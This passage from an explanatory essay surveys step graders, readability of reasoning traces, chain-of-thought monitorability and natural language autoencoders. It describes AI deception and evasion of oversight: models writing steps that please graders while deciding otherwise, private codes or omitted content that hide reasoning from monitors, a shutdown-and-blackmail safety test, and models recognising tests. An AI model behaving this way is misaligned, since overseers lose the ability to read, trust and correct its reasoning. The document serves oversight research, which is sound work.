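Claude had already answered when it described carrying the one, so the description could not have affected its answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and each line becomes part of the model's input for what it writes next, so a line can change the result. On hard problems, current models may write hundreds or thousands of these lines. Developers can grade them by checking whether each step is sound.

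A process reward model automates this grading by predicting whether a judge would approve each step of a solution. The alternative, an outcome reward model, predicts only whether the final answer is right. Developers use both kinds to choose between solutions and to provide rewards in training.

### OpenAI's step grader

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI made the case for step grading that later work builds on. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had compared grading each step with grading only the final answer on primary-school mathematics, and found little difference in final accuracy. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more human labels.

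In "Let's Verify Step by Step", OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, with one step per line. People marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first negative one. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used the labels to train a model to grade steps, and retrained it as more labels came in. Most of the solutions people marked had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current version of this grader, because the researchers expected to learn most from mistakes the grader had missed.

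The grader combines its step predictions by multiplying them. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability that step *i* is sound, a solution with *n* steps scores

$$
\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n
$$

For each of 500 test problems, the researchers used the step grader to score up to 1,860 solutions, and the highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems. The step grader beat both an outcome grader and a majority vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome grader and 61.3 percent for the majority vote.

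This comparison is uneven because the two graders had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of grader learned from identical solutions, with the large step grader replacing the human labellers. Step labels again produced the better grader at every quantity of data. Unlike a label on the whole solution, which shows only that something went wrong, a step label identifies where the error is.

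They also argue that step grading is safer because it rewards a model for following "a process endorsed by humans" instead of for reaching the answer by any means. In their tests, it also improved accuracy. But they used the grader only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore shows that step grades help find right answers, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from being rewarded for them.

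### What the labellers could approve

These labels were fairer to unexpected reasoning than a box around a dog, because labellers knew the right answer to each problem but had no reference solution. The researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution shown to labellers uses *x* for the numerator and solves *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, which gives 14. Another solver might write the fraction as 2*k*/(5*k*), so that 5*k* = 6*k* − 7 and *k* = 7, which makes the numerator 14 again. Labellers could approve both solutions, whereas a benchmark built around the first would penalise the second.

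The instructions still favoured reasoning that people can follow. A step counted as neutral or positive only if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and contained "only computations that can be verified easily". Every other step was negative, so a model that jumped straight to the correct value of a long sum would get the same label as one that made a mistake. The rule makes sense because labellers can't be expected to redo a page of algebra, but a grader trained on their labels can't distinguish wrong steps from those that are hard for a labeller to check.

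Because the step predictions are multiplied, one such judgement can sharply lower a solution's score. Suppose a solution has five steps that each get 0.95, for a score of 0.77. If the grader instead gives one step 0.40 because similar steps were rare in its training data, the score drops to 0.33, and a more conventional solution will probably win. This does harm if the unusual approach is the only one that works, but not if the conventional solution is also right.

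Lightman and colleagues report that the grader regularly picked out correct answers to problems that GPT-4 solved only a few percent of the time, which is some evidence that it could recognise rare solutions. But a solution that is rare for GPT-4 can still look ordinary to a mathematics teacher, so we can't infer from this how the grader treats reasoning that would surprise people.

### Labels from reruns instead of readers

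Labeling reasoning steps by hand is slow and expensive, especially when only experts can judge them. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labels with automatic ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes this method as one of the main ways to build datasets of labeled steps. A program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model finish it several times. The step's score is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75.

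The label estimates how often the model succeeds from a given step, and no human has to approve the step. A step that would baffle a teacher gets a high label if the model usually succeeds from there, which removes the preference for familiar reasoning at the labelling stage. However, the label doesn't measure whether the step itself is correct. A false step can score well if the model tends to correct the error later, and a sound step can score badly if the hard part of the problem is still ahead. The estimate is also rough with eight attempts. For a step with a true success rate of 50 percent, the typical error is about 18 percentage points.

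A grader trained on these labels still only estimates from the text whether a step is good. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such graders bring back the opacity and opportunities for gaming that developers had avoided by rewarding only answers a program can check. Some newer step graders learn from formal checking tools instead of human labels, which works where a tool can decide whether a step is valid. But when an AI agent is booking travel or repairing software, there may be no fact about whether a single action was correct until the results come in.

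### Measuring which steps matter

A grader that reads text can only be as good as the information in the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether the wording of a step reveals how much that step contributed to the answer. Their measure of contribution comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called advantage. Let *s* be the problem together with all the steps so far, and let *V*(*s*) be the chance that the model, continuing from there, will reach a particular answer. The importance of the next step *a* is the change it makes to that chance:

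$$
A(s, a) = V(s \text{ followed by } a) - V(s)
$$

The "particular answer" can be the correct answer or the one the trace originally ended with. Du and colleagues mostly used the original answer, which works even when the model was wrong and describes what the model actually did.

They estimated *V* by having the model continue 50 times from every step. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice, first for an error in the problem setup and then for one in the coordinates of point A. The two checks read alike, and a teacher would approve of both. The first made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52 percent to about 94 percent.

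Fifty reruns per step give a noisy estimate, so comparing one step with the next would, in the worst case, reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. The researchers therefore looked for lasting shifts and pooled the reruns from neighbouring steps where the chance appeared to stay level. For example, 25 level steps supply 1,250 reruns. They called a step consequential if they could be 95 percent sure that it had moved the chance by more than 10 points and could locate the shift at that single step. In simulations, this procedure almost never reported a shift that wasn't there, but it missed about half of the shifts of 15 points.

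The data cover 180 mathematics problems, from primary-school questions to olympiad qualifiers, with ten solutions each from three small open models in the Qwen3 family. A further set of solutions came from the smallest model with its longer "thinking" mode switched on. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 percent of the smallest model's steps without thinking mode and even less with it.

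Du and colleagues also found that larger models and thinking mode improved accuracy mainly by producing more solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards. The share of such solutions rose from 24 to 61 percent with thinking mode. The researchers describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. That wording could mislead, because the reruns also contain reasoning. A high chance of success at the first step means that the model nearly always reaches the correct answer by some route, but it may still need to write out its reasoning to do so.

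A step can likewise be necessary to the argument and have zero importance by this measure. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. The model has to work out each part, but if it would do so correctly every time, no single step changes its chance of success. The measure picks out the steps that do change that chance, but someone checking the argument still needs the others.

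The measure can also show when a whole trace made no difference. In another experiment, the small model judged whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly, sometimes after a prompt that hinted at the answer. The share of traces with at least one consequential step was 58 percent without the hint and 15 percent with it. The model still wrote readable reasoning when given the hint, but in most cases no sentence in it affected the verdict, including any that mentioned the hint.

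### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues then gave traces to four language models and asked them to rate each step's importance from the text. Larger models did better, but even the best fell far short of the highest achievable score, which is below perfect because the labels come from a limited number of reruns. The researchers estimated that score by using half the reruns to predict labels based on the other half. The best model's AUPRC was about a ninth of this estimate on the benchmarks used for training and a sixth on a new one.

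Next they trained the same four models as critics for the task. The table shows how often the critics were right about the 0.5 percent of steps they considered most important.

| Share of top-ranked steps that were consequential | Trace ended in a wrong answer | Trace ended in a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, familiar benchmarks | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling, familiar benchmarks | 61–62% | 72% |
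| Critics, new benchmark | 55–72% | 18–29% |
| Ceiling, new benchmark | 61–62% | 56% |

On wrong answers, the critics roughly matched the ceiling set by noise, which is a cautious estimate that a critic can exceed. Their precision fell to about half the ceiling when they had to name the top 2 percent of steps, but they would still help a person find where a solution went wrong. On right answers, the critics did better than random guessing (about 2 percent) but were still poor. Making them larger hardly helped, which suggests that most of the information they need is not in the text.

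The gap may be smaller than it looks. Small models often made up a wrong answer in the last line, so looking at the line that states the answer is an easy rule that works only for failures. The traces the critics read also came from small models, where a lucky sentence may affect the outcome more than it would in a frontier model.

The right-hand column shows discouraging results for people who oversee a model with unfamiliar but correct reasoning. They already have the correct answer and want to know what produced it. The evidence suggests that neither they nor an AI assistant should expect to find out by reading the reasoning. Du and colleagues tested no human readers, but people seem unlikely to do better than critics trained on thousands of examples. Rerunning the model does show what produced the answer, but a trace of 300 steps needs 15,000 continuations.

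This result is a problem for anyone who treats a step's grade as a guide to what the model relied on. It matters less for a grader that judges soundness, because a step can be sound without being important. Graders trained on rerun labels are closer to the target, since their labels measure the same chance of success. When the researchers asked which steps changed the chance of a *correct* answer, judges and critics did even worse. Lightman and colleagues found that a grader can be good at ranking whole solutions, but such a grader may still fail to locate the steps that made the difference.

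### Good training data that readers disliked

Developers often train small models on reasoning traces written by a larger one. If the most readable reasoning were also the most useful, the traces people prefer should make the best training material. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of trace. One was the raw output of DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, on problems it answered correctly. Two were another model's summaries and explanations of R1's traces. The last came from a simple program that picks out the relevant facts, so every trace was correct by construction.

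The task was to read dated facts about a person and answer questions about which events happened at the same time. The researchers trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of trace. R1's raw traces gave the best accuracy on three of the four. The program's correct traces and a set of deliberately incorrect ones gave some of the lowest accuracy.

They then recruited 100 people online (the paper's introduction gives 125), 25 for each kind of trace. Each participant read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5:

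| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | No major gaps | Consistent with the facts given | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, raw | 3.46 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanations of R1 | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Written by the program | 4.84 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

A developer who chose training data by these ratings would have taken the program's traces, from which the models learned least, and rejected R1's. This is the same selection effect as in the example of models A and B.

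The study is small, and the explanation for its results is uncertain. It used one benchmark, whose questions are easy for people, so a long trace seems excessive. R1's traces are verbose, while the summaries had to stay under 100 words. A model trained on long traces learns to write more before answering, which may have raised accuracy regardless of how readable the traces were. The summaries' high ratings support this explanation, because readers had little trouble with a condensed version of the same reasoning.

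The paper groups the "no major gaps" and "consistent with the facts" ratings under faithfulness, but participants who saw only the text could rate only its plausibility.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and write separate explanations for users. Their results don't support a conclusion that strong. A separate explanation is another account given after the answer, and a pleasant one might leave out a worrying sentence from the trace that an overseer needs to see.

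Instead of collecting ratings, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give a weaker model part of a stronger model's trace and measure how well it can finish the task. A trace that spells everything out should help more than one that skips steps. Across 84,000 traces from 12 models, traces from the most accurate models and the most efficient ones helped least. On mathematics and logic, how much a trace helped also predicted how well a weak monitor could verify it, although the link was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts.

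This supports the claim that strong models are harder to follow better than the crowdworkers' ratings do, because it depends on whether readers can use the trace rather than whether they like it. Grades from the open-source reward models that Roytburg and colleagues tested did not track whether readers could use the trace, so a high grade is little assurance that a weaker overseer can follow the reasoning.

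### Unreadable traces

Some traces are unintelligible as well as tedious. A comment on the forum post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes a phrase from the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The model may have found a private shorthand that carries more meaning per word than English. The commenter doubts this, since an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word, and suggests that the wording drifted because nothing in training rewarded o3 for writing like a person. If so, overseers could ignore the odd wording as harmless clutter, but a private shorthand would hide part of the reasoning from them.

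Reasoning that seems alien may also be the result of a technical fault. In 2025, a researcher who writes as Jozdien reported that R1 often produced unintelligible traces on hard science questions. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, using the same code and questions but a different company to run the model. An AI judge scored the traces for illegibility, and the average fell from 4.3 to 2.3. None of the new traces scored above 5, whereas a fifth of the originals had scored 7 or more. The share of fully correct answers rose from 36.6 to 40.5 percent. On the questions where the original traces had been least readable, the share of wrong answers fell from 78 to 48 percent.

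The gibberish therefore probably came from a poor installation of R1 and did not help it reason. Jozdien accepted most of this in a reply, but pointed out that unreadable text could still be better for a model than no text. In the original data, a trace's readability also had very little overall relation to whether its answer was right. A strange trace can be tested as Du and colleagues tested ordinary ones, by rerunning the model with and without the strange passage to see whether it contributes to the answers.

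### What readable reasoning is worth

It still matters whether people can read traces, because overseers use them for something other than grading. They look for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to fake a test result, and a trace doesn't need to be elegant, familiar or complete to reveal them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues on grounds of legal accountability that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

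On this view, readable reasoning is worth some loss of accuracy. I would apply this even to models that are usually right, because a correct answer does not excuse misconduct.

To monitor a trace, readers need what *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls legibility and coverage. Legibility means that a person can follow the text, and coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The paper treats faithfulness as a separate question. Neither legibility nor coverage requires the reasoning to be what the reader expected, so a proof by an unusual route can be fully legible.

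Step grades become risky when developers use them as a reward. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), rewarding good steps could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. But it could also teach a model to write steps that please the grader while it reaches its decisions in some other way. Leaving the steps out of the reward doesn't fully solve this, because the same weights produce the steps and the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only the outputs to look safe can make the reasoning look safe too.

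The opposite policy is to reward only correct answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that as this kind of training grows relative to training on human text, traces may drift away from readable language. Developers therefore have to choose between grading the traces, which may make them misleading, and leaving them ungraded, which may make them unreadable. A grader that checks only whether the text is in plain language would put less pressure on its content than one that approves or rejects each step, though a model could satisfy it with plain language that leaves things out.

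### Visible reasoning at the end of 2026

The value of reading traces depends on models continuing to reason in them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported in December that this is becoming less certain. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

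One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down at all. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large.

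Models have also had little control over what their traces contain. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring. The institute later found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit content in ordinary use.

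Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. Models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through traces to get harder as models improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures.

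The decline also appears in tests of misconduct. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

Unwritten reasoning is a particular problem for step grading. Suppose a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, then writes three correct lines. OpenAI's labellers in 2023 followed a rule that a line skipping most of the work is negative, because nobody can easily verify it. Training on such labels would push the model to fill in the missing lines. The new lines might help people check the answer, as Claude's school method does for 36 + 59, but they would be evidence of how the model found the answer only if changing them changed the answer.

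## Internal activations translated into English

When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, researchers can still record the series of activations it passes through. Each activation is a long list of numbers, so an overseer needs a translation, but nobody has a correct one to check it against. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a way to score an English description of an activation without a human reference, by measuring how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

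### The round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on some text and record its activation *h* at one word, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with *h* inserted where a word would normally go. It writes a few short passages of English, *z*.
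3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and produces its own list of numbers, *AR(z)*.
4. A program measures the distance between *h* and *AR(z)*.

Training tries to make the average squared distance as small as possible:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]
$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

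$$
\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}
$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

The method has led to at least one discovery about a model's training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, at points where nothing in the question suggested it. The researchers guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. Scoring against a human reference would have penalised these descriptions, because an annotator marking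 what mattered in the English question would not have written "Russian".

### Where human expectation returns

The loss doesn't require *z* to be readable or related in meaning to *h*. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

They therefore gave both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would most need in order to predict what came next. The researchers prompted it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ended. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that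 grew as the verbalizer's word choices moved away from those it made after the warm start. After this training, the verbalizer still used the layout of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with headings.

Claude never had access to the activations. Its summaries are guesses about what a reader of the text would have in mind, and because Claude was trained on human writing, they serve as an indirect human reference. Like the box around the dog, they would be the same whichever model was under study. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

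Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, measured how much these guesses matter by changing them. Their NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements in the guesses. But an NLA that started from entirely implausible statements rebuilt activations nearly as well as the normal ones, even though 99.3 percent of the statements it produced were implausible. The reconstruction score therefore hardly distinguishes two very different accounts of the same activations, and the normal NLAs' accounts look sensible largely because Claude's guesses did. The result doesn't prove that the normal NLAs were more accurate, because an implausible statement can be true.

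An NLA can also score well without describing the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the original text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA. This baseline resembles the dot in the centre of the photograph in the pointing game. A description that copied the last few words would get most of the NLA's score without revealing how the model had processed them.

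### States with no English description

The Russian example was unexpected, but English has a word for it. A model may also have states that don't correspond to any human concept, and an NLA could handle these in several ways.

An NLA's explanation could leave out information that affects the model's behaviour. An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20 to 40 percent of the variance is missing from the reconstruction. The missing part may be unimportant, but FVE doesn't measure effects on behaviour, so losing a small component that decides the answer would barely change the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which the model may be unable to put into words even though other techniques can detect it. They don't know how far this problem limits NLAs.

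The verbalizer could also describe an unfamiliar state with the nearest familiar phrase. It already does something similar with content that English can express. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an NLA's description of a sentence about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description mentions a real name but gives it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, though a fragment such as "zell" may still help the reconstructor. A reader can correct the name by looking at the sentence, but can't use the sentence to check whether a familiar phrase is standing in for an unfamiliar state.

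A third possibility is a private code, in which ordinary words acquire meanings that only the reconstructor can decode. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a reconstruction score can't rule this out. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "test" and "game" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructor would rebuild every activation as well as before, but the text would mislead a human reader. The warm start and the penalty tie words to their usual meanings, but those meanings can't describe a state that no human phrase fits.

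Evidence for such codes is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. If the wording had carried a code, the FVE should have fallen sharply. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two released NLAs. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used small models and artificial stories whose facts were known exactly. Codes developed in all five runs of standard training, and the reconstructor came to depend on false statements.

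### False claims about the input

A description usually includes claims about the text the model was reading, and researchers can check these. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text. Many were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat through training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

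The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both patterns were noisy, so reconstruction is at best a weak check on a single claim.

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even this result doesn't show that the reconstructor rewards truth. If it did, it shouldn't matter how close a false claim was to the subject. The order that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found is what one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness, since true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the text, and none were about what the model was doing with it, which is what an overseer wants to know.

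Later measurements are less favourable. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and an AI judge rated 76 to 93 percent of their claims as contradicted or unsupported by the text. When they repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. Anthropic had found a flat rate on its own models, but the two teams used different judges and definitions.

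The "unsupported" category is broad, however. It would probably have included the mention of Russian, which had no support in the question but correctly pointed to a fault in the model. Checking descriptions against the text therefore has a familiar bias towards what a reader would expect and against what the model has added. The invented names are still errors, but the percentage overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the *model*.

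Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The replacement made a detectable difference for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because the method also missed most effects in a control where a topic was known to be present. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it mostly reflects the general subject of a passage.

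### A model's suspicion that it is being tested

Anthropic's most important use of NLAs so far is in safety tests. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers are testing whether Claude will blackmail the engineer, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one transcript where Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but the NLA's text included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

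Nobody can directly check whether Claude believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should affect such a belief and measured whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

- **Tests and real use:** the rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations.
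- **Steering:** the researchers compared Claude's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested with those on a matched prompt that did not. Adding the difference to Claude's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism:** they had Claude rewrite test questions to sound like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

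These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something connected with testing, but Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief. A state that registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the changes in the same way. Some descriptions of SWE-bench responses do little more than name the benchmark's format, and a model can recognise a format without suspecting a trap. The steering experiment partly answers the objection, because its two prompts differed in whether they mentioned testing. But it shows only that the verbalizer mentions testing when researchers add the idea of testing to the activation. To show that the state works as a suspicion, researchers would need to suppress it and find that Claude then behaves as it does outside tests.

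The rates depend on how many words the researchers sample, so they aren't probabilities of belief either. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in writing. The descriptions didn't mention suspicion even right beside the words in which Claude voiced it. The absence of suspicion in NLA descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

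### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. In their invented example, a description lists apologetic words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the word list alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. The same limit applies to the sufficiency tests on highlighted words.

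An intervention can test what a description implies about the state's effects. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with the related rhymes, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation. Claude ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and "rabbit" disappeared when the change was strong enough. So the state influences the rhyme, as the description implied. The researchers read this result from Claude's output, so it doesn't depend on the reconstruction score.

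Anthropic advises readers to treat NLA text as a source of hypotheses and to confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers can check a planned rhyme or a fault in the training data, but they have no independent record of a suspicion or hidden goal in a production model.

Denamganaï measured how much the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For about 95 conversations with each of two open models, a program wrote a short true account, then altered one or two claims to make rival versions. An AI judge ranked the versions using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. A score of 0 means the judge did no better than with a description of a different conversation, and 100 means a perfect ranking.

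When the judge could read the conversation, it scored 92 to 100. When it had the NLA's description instead, it scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma. On the easier task of deciding which conversation an account belonged to, readers of Qwen's descriptions scored 58 to 74. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying a conversation than for determining what was true of it, as we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

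Denamganaï also tested a fact that an overseer couldn't learn by reading the conversation, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect the hint's influence, so the activations contained that information. But the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

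### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the model under study thinks it is being evaluated. Developers train it on questions with known answers, such as questions about an instruction they placed in the model's prompt. They can therefore check its answers against the facts, but only where people can establish those facts. On unfamiliar reasoning, the oracle has to generalise from questions that people already knew how to ask and answer.

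Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 percent. The oracles also confidently invented answers. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether Claude took the user for a Russian speaker might say yes because the question suggested it, whereas the NLA had mentioned Russian unprompted.

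In Denamganaï's test, an oracle that received only a general request for a description gave the judge a score of 19, so it didn't solve the problem either.

### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to what the reconstruction score can reward. Before comparing activations, an NLA rescales them to length 1. Many activations may fit the same description *z*. If their average is *μ(z)*, the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve is

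$$
2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert
$$

A description lowers the error only if it changes the average of the possible activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but left and right cancel out, so the average is still zero and the error is still 2. The verbalizer gets no credit for the description, even though it is true and useful.

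The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, which the reconstructor has to remove. If the blurred copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" in the description identifies it as "right" and lowers the error. The verbalizer's reward adds up these improvements over many levels of noise.

| | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard | Writing defects, Flow-NLA |
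|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The defects are counted per description. An AI judge could answer questions about the original text from the new descriptions about as well as before. The new descriptions are clearly better, but most of their claims remain unsupported. The new reward still favours whatever helps recover the activation, true or not. The researchers also did not run all the models in the same way, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

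Rewarding true claims directly can instead make the descriptions vague. When Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check the verbalizer's claims against the text throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they had become less specific. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised one referred to a "likely university setting". Adding the check only for a final 50 rounds, after 500 without it, made claims more accurate with little extra vagueness. Claude couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so it gave them no credit or penalty, and the training improved the claims that a reader could already verify.

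### Training the model so that claims can be verified

Dingeto's repair changes the model under study instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, attaches simple predictors to the model's activations during training. They try to read off facts that the developers have chosen, such as which of 64 words appeared in the text. The training objective becomes

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}
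$$

where the first term is the usual penalty for predicting text badly, the second is the predictors' error, and *w* sets the balance. The model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read. Developers can then check an NLA's claims against a new probe that had no part in the training.

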